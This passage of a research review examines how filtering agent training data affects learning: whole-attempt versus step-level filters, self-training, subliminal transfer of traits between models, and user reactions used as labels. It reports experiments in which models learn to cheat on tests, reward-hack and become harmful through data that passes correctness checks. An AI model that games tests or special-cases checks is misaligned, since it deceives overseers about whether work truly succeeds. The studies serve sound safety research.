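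The difference is 18 of 500 tasks, or 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company JetBrains, found that two runs of the same model on this benchmark can differ by up to 4.8 points.

EvoCUA instead adjusts the number of attempts. Xue and colleagues set a series of attempt budgets, each with a threshold success rate, and stop at the first budget where the agent meets the threshold. Suppose the budgets are 4, 16 and 64 attempts and the thresholds are 75%, 40% and 10%. A task that the agent solves three times out of four gets only 4 attempts and yields 3 successes. A task that it solves 20% of the time gets 64 attempts and yields about 13. Hard tasks then supply more of the training data, but the agent also makes many more failed attempts.

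### What discarding failures adds

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) contains the clearest warning against training on every attempt. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, attempted chains of up to five related changes to real repositories, carrying its code from each stage over to the next. GLM-4.6 also filtered the attempts by comparing the agent's code with the programmers' real change and scoring it between 0 and 1. An attempt needed at least 0.8 to pass, and the agent could revise its work up to three times in response to the judge's comments.

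The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own attempts at 1,181 tasks, with and without the filter. Its average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the three scores were 60.8%, 9.0% and 61.8%.

The filter prevented severe damage, but the gain over the untrained model was small and uneven. All of the net gain came from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where the score rose from 6.2% to 16.9%. On the other four benchmarks combined, the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse than the untrained model. The judge's comments may also have improved some of the attempts, so the comparison may measure more than the effect of selection.

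Filtering made a much smaller difference in an experiment by Slinko and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older Alibaba model, on software repair attempts from an existing collection. The model solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes, and the 5,000 failures without their harmful steps | 32.2% |

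Dropping the failed attempts added 2.4 points to the starting figure of 28.5%, even though it halved the data. Keeping the sound steps from failed attempts added 3.7 points, which is 1.3 more than dropping the failures entirely. Each figure is an average of seven runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3-point gain is 0.4 to 2.3. Part of that gain may come from training on twice as many trajectories.

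Three models trained only on failed attempts still solved 28.5% on average, four times the original model's score. Failures helped here but did harm in daVinci-Agency, probably because the starting models differed in ability. Qwen2.5-Coder could barely operate as an agent, so even an unsuccessful attempt showed it how to search a repository, edit a file and run a test. GLM-4.6 could already do these things and had little to gain from its own failures.

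### Sound steps in failed attempts

A filter that keeps or discards whole attempts throws away more good work as tasks get longer. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the attempt. An attempt of 57 steps, like the xarray repair, then succeeds 56% of the time, and one of 116 steps succeeds 31% of the time. At 426 steps, Marathoner's average on FrontierSWE, only 1.4% of attempts succeed, so the filter would discard almost all of them even though 99% of the steps were right. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true loss is smaller, but it also grows with length.

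Marathoner's joined tasks have the same problem. An agent that solves each of five unrelated tasks 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time, and the filter treats an attempt that solved four tasks the same as one that solved none.

In the collection that Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of attempts had failed. When they read 20 trajectories by hand, they found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. Their method gives each step t a weight w of 0 or 1 and minimises

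−Σ wₜ × log π(aₜ | everything before step t)

where aₜ is what the agent wrote at that step and π is the probability that the model gives it. A whole-attempt filter sets every weight in a failed trajectory to 0. Slinko and colleagues instead had a critic, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, label each step, and set the weight to 0 only for harmful ones. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the model sees a mistake and learns the step that follows it without learning to make the mistake.

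Among 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Removing flagged steps from successful attempts as well as failed ones lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. A passing test is apparently better evidence about an attempt than this critic's labels, so the critic is most useful on attempts that failed the test.

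Keeping the sound steps helped the model solve the same tasks more often, but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve. Given seven tries at each task, the model trained on successes alone and the one trained with the critic both solved 45.8% of tasks at least once.

Setlur and colleagues located mistakes in solutions to math problems by having a model finish each solution many times from each step. For an agent, each continuation requires restoring the environment and perhaps hours of work. A critic that reads each trajectory once is much cheaper, at $660 for 5,000 trajectories.

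Some failed attempts contain correct code. During reinforcement learning, about 20% of SWE-Master's attempts ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing more tests. When Song and colleagues tested the unsubmitted code, they found that 24.3% of these attempts had solved the issue. They then began scoring unfinished attempts too, giving those that solved the issue half the usual reward. A developer building a fine-tuning set could recover such attempts by running the tests on the agent's unsubmitted code.

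Xue and colleagues use failures in a later stage of training. They compare a failed attempt at a desktop task with a successful one and find the first step where the screens are equivalent but the actions differ. The model learns to prefer the action from the successful attempt at that step. It also learns to stop and reconsider at the screen that follows a mistake.

EvoCUA's 32-billion-parameter model completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. The gain came from training on both successes and failures. The model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to general-purpose training data in an unsuitable style. Checking the outcomes of desktop tasks cannot prevent such a loss, because the checks cover only tasks in the environment.

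### A teacher's attempts and the model's own

The successful attempts can come from a stronger teacher or from the model being trained. Marathoner first learned from Kimi K3's attempts, and SWE-Master from those of MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. In these cases, filtering determines which parts of the teacher's skill are passed on, and a large gain does not show that a model can improve itself.

A weak model needs a teacher because it has too few successes of its own to train on. Qwen3.5-9B solved no tasks on SWE-Marathon, so keeping only its successful attempts would have left no training data. In SWE-Master, training on teachers' successful attempts raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts then raised it to 61.4%. The second gain is much smaller, but it started from a higher score, where further improvement is harder.

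*ReTerm* (2026) trains a self-improving agent from Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that Marathoner started from. The agent gained 13.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, reaching 58.4%, while Marathoner gained 33.7 points. The two projects also differ in their data and test conditions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much a strong teacher can add.

A model may also learn more from its own attempts than from another model's. *daVinci-Agency* trained several models on the same 239 filtered trajectories, which GLM-4.6 had written. GLM-4.6's average score on six benchmarks rose by 0.034, while those of three smaller Qwen models rose by 0.004 to 0.012. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a model learned more from its own correct solutions than from those of GPT-4 and Gemini. But GLM-4.6 is also much stronger than the Qwen models, and may have gained more because it was better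 able to use such long examples.

The paper credits the improvement solely to GLM-4.6's self-exploration and optimisation within its tasks, since no stronger model took part. This explanation leaves out the programmers, whose changes supplied the tasks and whose already written code the judge compared with each of GLM-4.6's attempts.

The choice of tasks mattered too. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.441 on the six benchmarks before training. Training on 2,786 trajectories built from single changes lowered the average to 0.315, while training on the 239 built from chains of changes raised it to 0.475.

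### Models that choose what to explore

In all these experiments, the agents work on tasks set for them. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model without assigned tasks. Induction Labs, an AI company, let a model explore a computer terminal freely and trained it on what it found. According to the article, the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark kept out of training.

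The company trained a world model, which predicts what an environment will do next. For a terminal, the model reads the commands so far and predicts the output of the next one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) explains that developers have usually trained world models on trajectories from experts or stronger models, and that this training rewards exact wording over meaning. For example, two error messages can report the same missing file in different words, and a model that predicts either one gets the outcome right.

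Exploration of this kind needs no filter for correctness. Whatever the terminal prints is the true result of the command, so every command yields a verified outcome without anyone writing a test. The developer instead has to decide which experiences are worth collecting, because a model could run the same command a million times and produce only correct but useless examples.

IBTimes UK reports that the method, called intrinsic discovery, produced up to five times more diverse states. Variety is a sensible but imperfect aim, since a model can also produce endless new states by creating files with random names. The article says that the method used no human-supervised data "in that stage", so other stages may have used it. A model trained on a large amount of human text has also already learned which commands exist and which are likely to do something interesting.

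This account comes from a news article, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons above. Even if the result is correct, predicting a terminal's output is a different skill from choosing the commands that repair a program.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested self-directed exploration more thoroughly, though with simulated bodies and games instead of language models. It compared 24 rules for rewarding an agent's exploration. Some rules reward outcomes that the agent's world model failed to predict. Others reward visits to rarely seen states, or actions whose effects the agent can tell apart. The researchers then used each world model to train a controller for a specific task, before the agent had practised that task in the environment.

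In simulated movement tasks, many rules did as well as training on the task. In Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials and combines them into tools, the best rule reached 51% of the score achieved by training on the task. A simple reward for prediction error did well in this game, but many rules based on rare states or distinguishable effects were no better than random exploration.

Software work is more like Craftax than simulated walking, because a useful result often depends on many earlier steps done in the right order. An agent exploring out of curiosity may learn what each command does but seldom find such a sequence. A task with a test defines which sequence to look for.

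## Experiments on what correct answers can still pass on

A model trained on an answer learns from the whole text, including wording and reasoning that a correctness test doesn't check. It can therefore learn something unwanted from data that passes every such test. To look for these effects, researchers control the data's content and vary the model or instructions that produced it.

### Traits in unrelated data

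In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that has nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One model, the teacher, receives a standing instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction, then ask it to name its favourite animal.

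In the original experiment, student models trained by a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Code and worked mathematics also transmitted traits from teacher to student. Number lists from a teacher trained to be broadly harmful made the student harmful too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

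Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrasing because, unlike a list of random numbers, a paraphrase can be checked for correctness. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and did not mention the animal. Students of the teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

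Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults to dolphins. Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, while a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect. A filter that checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning would have accepted this data.

Skills and bad habits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, with any mention of spelling or counting removed. A student trained on those answers counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player can win only by cheating. Students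 learned from its number lists, using the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which carry more information than the numbers alone. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument applies to a teacher and student that start from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

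A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is w₁ + w₂, its preference for owls is w₂, and both weights start at 0. Training on owls moves the teacher to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so its answer to the number question becomes 1. A student whose weights also start at 0 then learns to give that answer. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because they affect the answer equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on the number question.

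Now suppose the student is a different model, whose answer to the number question is w₁ − w₂. Learning to answer 1 moves its weights to 0.5 and −0.5, which lowers its preference for owls. The same data has a different effect because the two models connect numbers and owls differently.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training questions respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

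Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The overlap may still be too small to affect behaviour, and the argument covers only a small step, so experiments have to show which traits come through.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in roughly that direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity the same way. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

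### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose rank sets its capacity. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after rank-32 training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 512 it named them in only 10.3%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, and it named wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without it.

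Later work contradicts the claim that the effect is only an artefact of LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical increase in preference in those cases.

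| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
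| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is rarer and much weaker. In the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer to a model from another family. That model scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. But training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

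Some of the "subliminal" signal is simply how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, the random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. A statistical comparison with an ordinary model's lists could detect the difference in frequencies, though nobody would notice it by reading them.

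A filter can also create a trait that no teacher had. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with uniformly random numbers and calculated how training on each would affect a model's favourite animal. By excluding selected numbers from training, they changed which animal the model named. This preliminary result shows that choosing among equally acceptable examples can change a model's behaviour. The method required a deliberate calculation for each model, so the result does not show that an ordinary test suite has the same effect by accident.

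### Honest programs that taught cheating

The data in those experiments contained no readable trace of the trait. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) studied honest answers preceded by reasoning that often showed what the model had been told to do. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, such as by writing a special case for that test's input.

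The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. Under this instruction it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with another model and by hand. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program. They removed the instruction from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

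On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. In the main control, the researchers trained on honest answers but left the instruction in place, and cheating fell. The increase therefore depended on the model writing the answers under one instruction and learning from them under another.

The reasoning in the kept examples is a likely explanation. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, where the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test, then decided to "implement the correct logic first" and wrote a correct program. The model has such thoughts in response to the instruction. When the researchers delete the instruction before training, the model learns to think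 about the tests unprompted, which can lead it to write a special case on a new problem.

A second control trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to test whether the effect was purely subliminal. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often before training. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in place. The answers' readable reasoning about tests probably explains why the effect appeared in every model, since it means much the same to any of them. The effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

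The post also reports that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as examples that all cheated but kept the instruction. This comparison exaggerates the danger of honest examples, because a model trained with the instruction can learn to cheat only when told to. Cheating examples without the instruction produced the most cheating. *Countdown-Code* found that fine-tuning data with as little as 1% cheating examples can teach a model to cheat, so removing dishonest answers is still worthwhile.

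The researchers did not train a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose after such training, the honest code itself would be passing on the trait. Otherwise, developers could avoid the problem by discarding the reasoning, though the model would then miss any useful reasoning it could have learned from it.

### Filtering by outcome and by process

An outcome filter checks the final answer, while a process filter checks the steps that led to it. If a good answer only needs an honest program, the 146 examples have a precision of 100%. If the reasoning must also show no intention of satisfying a wrong test, precision is lower, and the outcome filter cannot measure it.

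In a larger example from medicine, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning about medical licensing questions (*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*). They kept reasoning that reached the right answer, showing DeepSeek-V3.2 that answer where necessary, as in *STaR*. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with training. The share of its reasoning steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, according to a judge model that assessed each step separately. Two clinicians labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found an increase of about 13 percentage points.

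On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate in its reasoning rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A check of only the final answers would accept all of this reasoning for the next round of training.

The teacher's reasoning on the test questions had errors in 17.3% of steps, fewer than the student's before training. The student seems to have learned to write like an expert without learning enough medicine to get the details right, so a stricter filter on the teacher's reasoning might not prevent the decline. Removing the examples written with the answer in view reduced the increase in errors by about a quarter.

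A reasoning trace can contain errors and still include a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 traces and found 24 with a correct answer and at least one error. The model lacked a valid argument for its answer in only two of those 24. In some of the others, the model had corrected its own mistake. Human raters disagreed most about this kind of exploratory reasoning, which makes it hard to write a rule for a process filter. A strict rule could also discard the long attempts at hard problems that proved useful in *Hint Tuning*.

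Checking the process can work well if the check is exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. Reinforcement learning with an exact check of the explanation raised its score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. A reward based only on the outcome gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, and the score ended at 0.714. With a weaker check that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough.

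### Remedies and the evidence for them

The letter-counting and Pythia experiments suggest that using a generator from another model family should block most of the hidden signal. It does not block the influence of reasoning written out in the answers, which is how GPT-4o-mini's answers affected other OpenAI models. It also gives up the advantage Setlur and colleagues found in training a model on its own solutions.

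Less evidence supports rewriting the data. Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases carried the trait, but the teacher that wrote them had the trait itself, so the experiment does not test rewriting by a neutral model. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studied deliberately planted traits, paraphrasing and inspection by a judge model reduced the effect only marginally, even though teacher and student came from different model families.

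Inspecting the reasoning would be a direct response to the cheating experiment, but the post does not test it. One of its researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in other models. Developers already use such filters for different purposes. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) removes wrong answers, then uses a judge model to remove reasoning with invented or irrelevant steps. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) used a judge to check for typos, broken formatting and irrelevance, and instructed it not to assess scientific accuracy. Neither filter checks for unwanted intentions, and reading a list of numbers would not reveal a preference for owls.

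A developer who knows which instruction shaped the answers can leave that instruction in the training examples. This lowered cheating in the control experiment, but it cannot help if the trait is unknown or came from the teacher's earlier training.

Egan and colleagues offer a method for finding and suppressing unknown traits. The teacher writes several data sets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait of the teacher should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the change from a skill should vary with the task. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of the changes. Changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 score 150, while the larger but less consistent changes of 2, 5 and 8 score only 0.8. Exaggerating the highest-scoring direction makes the model mention the trait in unrelated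 conversations, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The method recovered animal preferences with almost no loss of skill at the tasks, but it would miss a trait that varies between data sets.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), student models wrote their own answers to harmless questions, and a harmful teacher only scored each word. The students still became harmful, more so than after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Filtering the teacher's text could not have prevented this, because the students never trained on any. Training with a well-behaved teacher reversed the damage.

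### Relevance to production training

The most important condition, a shared base model, is common in self-consuming loops. For example, *STaR* and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 retrained an earlier, clean copy of the model on answers from a later version. Starting from a clean copy discards unwanted changes in the weights, but training on the changed model's answers can bring some of them back. In the two-weight example, a fresh student trained on the first student's answer would also end at 0.5 and 0.5, so the trait would not fade in later rounds.

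Dubiński and colleagues say their experiments do not establish how much such transfer matters in production, where training sets are larger and more varied. Some traits also transferred only weakly through ordinary text. The researchers trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number lists did so 23.5% of the time. A student trained on the numbers alone did so at most 17.0% of the time, even with 4.5 million lists.

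The cheating experiment used 146 examples from one kind of programming task. Its researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Askin and colleagues cite a study closer to practice, in which developers removed episodes of reward hacking from a production training pipeline and the resulting model was still misaligned.

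## Experiments that use people's reactions as the filter

Most requests to a chatbot come without a test suite or an answer key, so the user's reaction is often the only outside evidence of whether the answer was good. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers who want more data have to infer approval from what people write and do next.

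### Turning a reaction into a label

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a written reply has to be interpreted before it can be used as a label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort each message that follows an answer into one of six categories. The message can praise the answer, contain no feedback, or complain in one of four ways: by rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting the error, or asking for something that was missing. Training methods usually reduce these categories to positive or negative, which discards what the user said was wrong.

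Software often fails to recognise feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations that they had already labelled by hand. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the real cases. Some reactions are also ambiguous to a human reader. A user who repeats a request may be rejecting the first answer or may want a second version, and a programmer may copy a function because it looks right or to find out what is wrong with it.

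Chang and colleagues used webcams to track paid workers' gaze and also recorded their mouse movements while they compared answers from two language models. A program that saw only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples they later tested on. The mouse data helped most with long answers, because people have to scroll to read them. Eight language models improved nearly three times as much when trained on predictions that used the mouse and gaze records as when trained on predictions from text alone.

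### Silence and uneven chances of feedback

Copying an answer leaves a record without interrupting anyone, but a missing copy doesn't show that the user disliked the answer. People also copy some kinds of answer far more often than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write an observed copy as a product:

copy = liked × acts

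Each term is 0 or 1, so the user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on it. An uncopied answer could have been liked by a user who didn't act, disliked by a user who would have copied a better one, or disliked by a user who never copies.

Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational ones, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones. For 1,000 answers of each kind, the log would contain 300 copies of factual answers and 30 of conversational ones. A reward model trained with every uncopied answer labeled as disliked would learn that factual answers are liked ten times as often, although users like both kinds equally often.

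Wang and colleagues' correction, ImplicitRM, trains one predictor for y, the probability that the user likes an answer, and another for t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. The chance that an uncopied answer was liked is then

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

which comes to 43% for the factual answers in the example and 59% for the conversational ones. ImplicitRM counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked in these proportions, updates both predictors, and repeats.

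The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three collections of explicit ratings after hiding some of the approvals. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgements, a reward model that treated silence as disapproval explained 55% of the variation in the true ratings, and ImplicitRM explained 79%. ImplicitRM explained 68% if it ignored the possibility that a user liked an answer without copying it, and 65% if it did not learn how t varies. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, ImplicitRM raised the share explained from 12% to 31%.

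ImplicitRM depends on assumptions that developers cannot check from copy records. These records show only the share of users who like an answer multiplied by the share of those users who copy it. A 30% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. A developer could distinguish these cases by asking a random sample of users what they thought. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of the groups are already correct, and the method treats every copy as approval.

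### Feedback in real conversations

Liu and colleagues looked for written feedback in two public logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In the conversations the researchers labelled by hand, 43 of 74 users' second messages in LMSYS contained feedback, as did 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, almost every message did. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the LMSYS conversations came from a set earlier researchers had chosen for its feedback, and people who are satisfied with an answer often leave without sending a second message. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

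In both logs, the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users praising a model for complying with a request it should have refused. The requests behind praised answers were also the worst written in LMSYS but the best written in WildChat, which may reflect users' satisfaction with good answers to demanding questions. A model trained on praise from either log would learn both from users who reward harmful compliance and from users who reward good answers.

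Liu and colleagues then tested whether knowing what a user complained about is more useful than knowing only that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests, either from the request alone or after reading the original answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. For comparison, they also trained on the original answers with KTO, a method that raises the probability of answers labelled good and lowers the probability of those labelled bad. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat. The two benchmarks use different scales, and higher is better on both.

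| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by users' reactions (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

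Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, it did worse than ignoring users' reactions. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users left unsaid, which helps with vague requests but distracts the model when users have already spelled out what they want. For example, a user who asks for a chart and then for a label on one axis has shown what the first answer lacked, but another user may have specified every label in the original request.

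Errors in recognising complaints may have made this worse. If GPT-4o-mini mistook an ordinary follow-up for a complaint, the new answer would address a question the user had not yet asked. Much of the improvement in the last three rows came from GPT-4o-mini, which is much stronger than either student, and random requests were enough to produce it.

### Five filters in one training loop

Liu and colleagues trained once on old logs, whereas Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from its users every night. The paper compares several filters under otherwise similar conditions. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempts 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. At night, a filter picks the attempts worth learning from, and the agent fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on them and on recent lessons from earlier nights.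 Kongsilp made 127 runs, lasting from about two weeks to a year.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads a request, searches, and buys something within 15 steps. The benchmark scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. Every morning the agent took a test of 50 shopping tasks it never trained on. The table shows the average test score, out of 100, after 14 days with a user who reacts plainly to the outcome.

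| Filter | What it uses | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Clear praise from the user, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-judgement | The agent's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judgement with reaction | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | Nothing | 14.2 |

The self-judging agents learned almost as fast as the one trained on true outcomes, averaging 55 on day 7, but then lost most of the gain. Five agents that also received the user's words ran for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level of 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end. An agent trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Three other add-on designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

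Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts, which probably contributed to the decline. The comparison is imperfect because every filter except the true outcome gave the agent a second try after a rejected attempt and trained it on the pair. The skill was also narrow. Training on true outcomes raised the share of test tasks in which the agent bought something from 19% to 99%, but its purchases fitted the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the agent stopped buying.

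### Polite thanks for failures

Kongsilp also built a filter to classify reactions, using a second 0.6-billion-parameter model that stays fixed while the agent learns. Its input is the request, the user's words and the user's next move, but not the agent's work. It outputs yes, no or unclear, and the agent learns only from cases marked yes. With the plain user, the first version worked fairly well, and four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14.

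Kongsilp then made the simulated user more lifelike by having it reply vaguely, stay silent or give up politely. The second version of the reader had accepted only 2.9% of negative reactions in its own tests, but three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave the attempt the maximum score with 92% confidence.

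A filter with such a low error rate could do so much damage because good attempts were rare, which is when the precision formula implies errors matter most, and because its errors were concentrated in the most common reaction to failure. An untrained agent buys nothing in about 80% of its attempts, or 24 a day, and the simulated user gives up politely after half of those. The second reader accepted 15.8% of polite surrenders and complaints, so by a rough calculation the first night's training data would include about two failures, with few successes to outweigh them. The collapsed runs had learned from one to three such failures that night.

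The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it accepted 1.0% of polite surrenders and complaints. It also accepted fewer plain acceptances than the second version, 59% compared with 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the agent trained on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite surrender on its first night. Kongsilp designed this version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers reply, so the result on this simulated user is weaker evidence than a test on new users would be.

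### Clean lessons that faded

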